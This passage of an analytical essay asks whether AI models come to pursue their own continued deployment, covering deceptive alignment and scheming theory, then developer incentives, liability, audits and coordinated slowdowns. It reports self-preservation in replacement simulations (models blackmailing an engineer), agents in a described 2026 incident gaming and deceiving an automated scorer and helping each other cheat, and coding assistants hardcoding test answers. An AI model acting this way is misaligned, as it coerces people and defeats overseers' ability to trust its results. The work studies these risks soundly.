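This kind of pretence, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, has three conditions. The model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The model must understand that it is being selected, and for what. And it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues mention that developers might not deploy a model, which would reduce its influence and so be a threat to most long-term objectives. They establish that the reasoning is coherent, but do not show that training has produced a model that reasons this way.

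### What a reward strengthens

*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute about whether systems trained on reward come to want it. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues that they generally do not. In the simplest reinforcement learning, the reward only sets the size of each update. If a model earned the reward by working out how to fix a program, the update strengthens the computations that led to the fix. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped produce the response.

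The same argument applies more strongly to continued use because, unlike a reward, a decision to retire the model a year later doesn't enter the calculation that changes its weights. Training could strengthen a concern about retirement only if the model had that concern during training and it led to better-rewarded answers.

Gwern, another writer on AI, replies that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some systems, for example, plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument is also weaker for language models than for an agent that starts from random weights. Language models are trained on text about rewards, tests and shutdowns before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen relevant thoughts that are already available. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens.

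### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers whether models might perform well in training in order to gain power later. His subjective estimate of the chance is about 25 percent for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained by ordinary methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

His main reason for concern is that many different goals would lead to such behaviour. Models that wanted to prove theorems, make money or protect animals could each decide that they should first get through training. The goals that produce equally good performance without this step are much more specific.

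This argument gives less support to the idea that models will value survival for its own sake. Carlsmith discusses models that value "my survival" in this way as one of several alternative routes to scheming. He considers a number of these routes more speculative and notes that they require more specific goals. Someone who thinks scheming is fairly likely can therefore still doubt that models will value continued use for its own sake.

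Carlsmith also gives reasons why training might not produce schemers. Schemers have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate, which could lower their performance. Cooperating might not preserve their goals, because training keeps adjusting a model's weights even when the model scores well.

Carlsmith uses "episode" for the period over which training pushes a model to do well. If a coding task takes an hour and the reward depends only on that hour, training doesn't reward the model for being in use next year. Before a model understands how its training works, training will tend to remove any concern for next year that reduces the model's reward now. Training on longer tasks could weaken this effect.

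### What a retired model can learn

The strongest objection to the inference is that retiring a model doesn't train it. When a company withdraws a model, it stops running the weights but doesn't change them. Suppose one of a company's ten models acts to stay in use, and the company retires the other nine. The share of models in use with that motive rises from 10 to 100 percent, but the remaining model already had the motive and no model has learned anything.

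A model learns nothing from being withdrawn, just as an animal learns nothing from dying. Natural selection still shapes animals' motives because the survivors have offspring that resemble them. Selection after release can shape the motives of AI models only if something similar carries its results into later behaviour.

One way models could come to pursue their own continued use is through the next training run. This can happen only if the developer reuses the weights, answers or training recipe of a model that stayed in use, any of which may carry over its motives, or rewards the next model for whatever brought users back. Rewarding what brought users back still only strengthens the tendency to win users over, which a model can do without any idea that it might be retired.

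Text about earlier models offers another route, but only if it is available before the developer finishes collecting training data. A new model may be trained on reports that users campaigned to save GPT-4o, or that a company withdrew a model for misbehaving. This could give it the knowledge that Hubinger and colleagues' second condition requires. Knowing what leads to retirement would not necessarily make a model try to avoid it, although a model might also imitate the many fictional machines that resist being switched off. A released model that finds such text through a web search can use it in that conversation, but its weights stay the same.

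The third route is learning during use, which can happen if the developer keeps updating a model's weights after release or gives it a memory that lasts between conversations. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that continual learning blurs the line between training and deployment. The essay itself considers a memory that every running copy of a model can read and change. Notes that help the model keep its users could then spread from copy to copy within days, even if its weights stay fixed. If the developer erases the memory when retiring the model, this route closes too.

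The objection is therefore strong against the idea that models learn from retirement by experience, but weaker against the idea that a model could infer that retirement would interfere with its goal. The robot whose goal is to reach corner B has never been scrapped, but if it has information that developers scrap robots, it can infer that being scrapped would keep it from B. People likewise avoid fatal accidents without having died in one. A model would still need a goal that extends into the future, and the retirement of earlier models does not by itself give it one.

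### Simulations of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested how models react to being replaced. In a simulation described in Claude Opus 4's system card, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails saying that a newer AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair, even though the emails said the new system shared its values. Anthropic had deliberately left it few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement. When it had other options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as pleading with managers.

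In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent, so the problem was not specific to one company's training.

The study also tested goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. Some models acted harmfully because the company's plans conflicted with a goal in their instructions, although nobody threatened to replace them. This suggests that they were protecting the assigned goal. But some also acted harmfully when they faced replacement with no goal conflict. Assuring them that the replacement would pursue the same goal reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. The remaining harmful behaviour could reflect a wish to continue operating, imitation of stories about threatened machines, or poor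 reasoning.

It is also unclear how seriously the models took the scenario. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the explanation that it was only playing along with an obvious story, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may have caused the difference.

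Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in these scenarios. Training can evidently remove the behaviour. But the scenarios are now well known, and newer models often recognise tests, so the improvement does not show whether models had a motive in 2025 or whether it has since disappeared.

### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides evidence from real misbehaviour rather than a fictional office scenario. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many of the agents had been given test tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for another way to get a passing score.

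The investigators examined the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 said they wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, but for about 60 percent the main one was to understand how the scoring worked. Avoiding retirement or replacement was not among the reasons listed.

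Some agents even gave up their own chance of success by volunteering for experiments that could end their runs, because the results might help others cheat. This is evidence against a strong drive to keep a run going, but ending a run does not retire a model, since the weights remain available for other runs. Several volunteers believed the scoring program would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. One hesitated because it still had much of its computing budget left, which suggests it was as concerned for the task as for itself.

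A more informative fact is that the agents tried hard to deceive the automated scorer but rarely mentioned hiding from people in their written reasoning. A model pursuing its own continued use should have tried to hide from people in particular, because they decide whether to retrain or withdraw it. The agents' behaviour fits the pursuit of a high score much better than the pursuit of continued use.

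Pursuing a score could still lead an agent to resist being switched off. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post about the attack, raises the question of what such an agent would do if a shutdown would prevent it from getting a good result. The incident did not test this. An agent that resisted only until it had its score would be trying to keep running for hours, not to stay on the market for years.

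Wijk and colleagues had limited time, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and did not check the classification of reasons in detail. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Nearly all the other agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Written reasoning may also leave out motives. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

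### Telling a motive from a habit

Developers could test for a motive by changing what leads to continued use and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. For the chatbot that offers more help at the end of its answers, a developer could tell one group of copies that it will retire them if they make such offers. If they then made fewer offers, that would suggest a wish to stay in use, but they might merely have taken the announcement as a hint that people dislike the offers. To check for this, the developer could tell a second group that making the offers will cause the retirement of a different company's chatbot.

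| Explanation | Offers will retire this chatbot | Offers will retire another company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Offers continue | Offers continue |
| Wish to stay in use | Offers fall | Offers continue |
| Response to a hint | Offers fall | Offers fall |

The evidence for a motive would be stronger if the chatbot also found new ways to stay in use in tasks unlike those in its training, and accepted a lower reward to do so. The developer could test whether the chatbot valued continued use for its own sake by offering to replace it with a successor that would pursue its other goals equally well. A chatbot that cared only about those other goals would have no reason to object.

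Training records could provide separate evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly. If a developer found that raters had rewarded closing offers thousands of times, habit would be enough to explain them. The developer could then train a matching model without those rewards. If the offers disappeared, habit would explain them. If the new model found other ways to keep its users, a more general motive would become more likely.

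A model that wanted to stay in use and recognised the experiment might keep making offers at the same rate to look harmless. An unchanged rate is therefore weaker evidence of a habit than a rate that changes with the model's own prospects of staying in use is of a motive.

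## Changing the criteria

A company that earns more from a flattering chatbot than from a blunt one has a reason to keep the flattering one, regardless of either model's goals. Most proposals to influence which models stay in use therefore focus on changing developers' incentives.

### Strong rewards for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. It mentions critics who feared that pay tied to test scores would draw teachers away from encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

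Suppose a chatbot team on a fixed salary is willing to work 10 hours a day and doesn't mind how it divides the hours. Some go to growth, which the company measures by revenue, and the rest go to user welfare, which it cannot measure. Let the value of a day's work be the hours spent on growth multiplied by the hours spent on welfare. On fixed pay, the team follows an instruction to split its time equally, and the value is 5 × 5 = 25. If the company pays a bonus for growth, every hour on welfare costs the team money, so it spends all its time on growth. The bonus may lead it to work 12 hours instead of 10, but the value falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

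Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that fixed pay is best whenever the unmeasured task is vital in this way and the worker can freely move effort between the two. In less extreme cases, a smaller bonus is best. If the company measures growth accurately, the best bonus for an hour of growth work is

g − d · w

where g is the value of that hour, w is the value of an hour of welfare work, and d is the number of welfare hours that each growth hour displaces. With g = $100 and d = 0.5, the best bonus is $50 if w is $100 and zero if w is $200. If w is $300, the company should discourage growth work.

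This is an argument against giving the people who shape a chatbot's tone a target such as OpenAI's goal of 5 percent more daily users. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. OpenAI had a separate team for the chatbot's tone in April 2025, but that team could not stop the launch.

A company can pay its staff fixed salaries, but it still earns its money from sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare the managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants, who typically get no bonus for sales or profit, with franchise owners, who keep at least 90 percent of sales. The owners can safely have such strong incentives because they also gain or lose from the restaurant's long-term value. An AI company has the same strong incentive to sell, but if its AI's advice ruins a user's friendship, the user bears most of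 the loss.

### What a contract leaves out

A developer cannot list every behaviour it wants from a model. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem with contracts between people, which are also usually incomplete. A contract to paint a house, for example, doesn't forbid the painter to pour leftover paint into a neighbour's pond. Laws and shared norms fill the gap, so the painter knows not to do it, and a court would not treat the omission as permission.

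A reward that counts only passed tests has a similar gap, and some coding assistants have exploited it by writing the expected answers into their programs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could interpret an incomplete instruction in light of the norms around it, as the painter does. But developers would have to train this ability with rewards that also have gaps.

The comparison also applies to rules for developers. A law that requires ten tests gives a company no reason to run an eleventh. A general duty to take reasonable care lets a court decide afterwards that the eleventh was necessary, but the company cannot know in advance exactly what the law requires.

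### When users' own checking is enough

Users can discipline a developer by checking its product and leaving if it is unsafe. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Trust or Check?* to work out when this is enough. In their model, a user and a developer interact for r rounds. The developer earns b in each round that the user adopts its AI. It supplies either a safe version, which costs c extra per round, or an unsafe one, which brings a penalty of v in each round of use. Some users never check. Others check each round, which lowers their payoff, and stop using the AI after one unsafe round.

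The table shows the developer's average payoff per round for b = 4, c = 0.5, v = 0.1 and r = 10, values that Bashir and colleagues use in several simulations.

| Users | Safe AI | Unsafe AI | Safe AI pays better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt and never check | b − c = 3.5 | b − v = 3.9 | v > c |
| Check and leave if unsafe | b − c = 3.5 | (b − v)/r = 0.39 | v > rc − (r − 1)b |
| Never adopt | −c = −0.5 | 0 | never |

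When users never check, providing safe AI is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. When users do check, it is worthwhile here even without a penalty, as long as safety costs less than 3.6 per round. If people use a product only once, r is 1 and the first two conditions become the same, so checking afterwards doesn't help.

With the numbers in the table, safe AI is more profitable than unsafe AI once about 11 percent of users check, even if the rest adopt without checking. But a user with a safe developer saves money by not checking, so the number of checkers tends to fall until unsafe AI is more profitable again.

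In one set of simulations, developers stayed safe when checking cost little and alternated between safe and unsafe when it cost 0.5 per round. When it cost 1, a quarter of what safe AI was worth to the user, developers became unsafe and users stopped using AI. Safety was more robust when users and developers learned by trial and error, which kept more strategies in use. With the standard settings, it still collapsed when checking cost 2.

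A penalty greater than c keeps AI safe once everyone uses it, even if nobody checks. It does not guarantee that a market reaches that point, because in this model developers pay the penalty only when people use their AI. With v = 1, c = 0.5 and no checkers, safe AI is worth building only if more than half of users adopt it. If unsafe AI does users more harm than good, developers can therefore keep offering unsafe products that nobody uses, however large the penalty.

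If unsafe AI still benefits users on balance and the penalty is below c, people keep using it and developers keep supplying it. A flattering chatbot that is also good at tax questions probably fits this case.

The model assumes that one check reveals whether the AI is safe, which is more realistic for code than for personal advice. It leaves out developers that behave well only until users stop checking, and harm to anyone except the user. Checking by users may therefore be enough for a company that runs an assistant's code every day. Regulation is needed when checking is too expensive or when the AI harms other people.

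### Measuring outcomes over months

If companies could measure user welfare better, they could reward growth with less risk of neglecting welfare. A developer running an A/B test could also ask both groups three months later whether they are glad they got the chatbot's advice and what has happened since.

Waiting longer before comparing versions can change which one performs better, as it did in the 30-day trial by Irvine and colleagues. A large company could afford a similar trial that measured welfare. To detect a rise in regretted advice from 10 to 11 percent of users, it would need answers from about 15,000 users per version. If one user in five replied, it would have to ask 75,000 people per version, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't.

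Time is a harder problem because many models stay in service for only about a year, and a three-month trial before release would take up a large part of that time. A company could instead release the model after a short trial, keep a random group of users on the old version, and use the later results to choose the next training recipe. If the new model turned out to be worse, the other users would still have it in the meantime.

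People may also remain glad of bad advice, so a trial should ask about events too, such as whether two sisters are speaking again.

### Tests that can block a launch

When an employer cannot measure a task well enough to reward it, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting the activities that compete with it. A behaviour test that can block a launch is one such restriction. OpenAI acted on its own test when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but competition can weaken such self-restraint. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

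Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. His November 2026 proposal would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers would also have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, which matters because much of the selection takes place before release. The tests would focus on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, so they might not have stopped the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

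In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory testing but doubts that it will constrain companies in practice. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, separate from its own policy. A company that wanted to evade the rules could likewise write reports that satisfied the law without changing its decisions.

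Strict rules might also protect large companies from competition. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. A $10 million test would cost 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 10 percent for one with $100 million. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but a small company that built such a model would still have to follow them.

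### Making developers pay for harm

Liability can make a company take account of harm to people who never chose its product. Suppose one version of an agent earns its developer $10 million more than another but does $15 million more damage to outsiders. Without liability, the developer has a reason to release the more harmful version. If it expects to pay for the damage with probability q, it prefers the safer version when 15q > 10, or q > 2/3.

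In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that new regulation should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with the new rules should not protect them from that liability. He also thinks liability alone is not enough, and thezvi agrees.

There are good reasons to doubt that liability would be enough. The probability q is low when victims don't know what harmed them or can't prove it, as with most bad advice from a chatbot. A developer that took reasonable care pays nothing, even if its product does harm. And a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it.

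Compulsory insurance would charge developers before any damage occurs. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, an insurer offering full cover would have to charge at least $10 million a year to break even on average. A safer model should cost less to insure. But insurers have few past claims to help them estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe, so they would have to rely on tests of the model, despite the weaknesses of those tests.

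### Who chooses the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can select among auditors as it does among models. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 30 percent chance of approving a borderline model. If a regulator assigns one at random, the model has a 30 percent chance of approval. If the developer can consult all five and submit only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 83 percent.

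In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework that would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, The Decoder reports. It would also include a system for rating and assigning evaluators. But an evaluator paid by the developer still depends on it for at least the audit fee. Paying evaluators from a fund to which all developers contribute would avoid this.

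Independent evaluators may get less access, because a company is likely to show more to evaluators it trusts. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI's help. An assigned auditor without Anthropic's cooperation might not have been able to make this estimate.

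Amodei proposed in September that developers give the same access as employees to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. According to thezvi, companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the company's goodwill.

### Easier switching between providers

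Checking an assistant protects users only if they can leave. Suppose switching takes a user $60 worth of time, because they would lose their conversation history and have to set up a new assistant. If the new one is worth $5 a month more, the user needs a year to make up for that time, and by then the developer may have retired the model. Requiring providers to export histories and settings in a common format could reduce the time needed to switch, but a business still could not move a fine-tuned model whose weights belong to the provider.

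Easier switching is risky because it would make an assistant's growth, in Price's equation, depend more strongly on the traits that attract users, whether or not those traits are good for them. It would help customers abandon a coding assistant that cheats on tests, but it could also help a flattering chatbot spread faster. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users in large groups ended up mostly with selfish assistants even though they could switch freely.

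### Slowing down together

Developers may all prefer a slower pace but still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both take time for safety work and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each developer therefore gains 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A penalty for racing removes this incentive if it is greater than 1, or greater than 2 if outsiders detect only half of violations.

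In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes this competitive pressure. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development if necessary. Some signatories had doubts, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

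Amodei went further on 12 September and proposed embedded evaluators, a pace of development set jointly by democratic governments and industry, and international coordination with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace in nine hours that Saturday. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

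By the end of November, the first and third proposals had made some progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a White House accord had recommended similar measures to the industry, and the United States had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But companies still had no common standard for the pace itself. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that the company was making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that OpenAI's pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost".

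OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass certain capability levels. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average next-token loss. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A training objective would then help decide which models a company may build.

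Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, and a model can improve at hacking without predicting ordinary text any better. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other tests. The company does not specify in its statement who would enforce the limits.

The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

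Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows the original date and will see when the training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share listing, and it released new models in September and November. Tech Trenches still believes the company postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

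It is also unclear how much harm the delay did. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

A rival that would slow down only if Anthropic did cannot tell from Anthropic's announcement whether Anthropic has slowed down. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming to other developers when each large training run starts.
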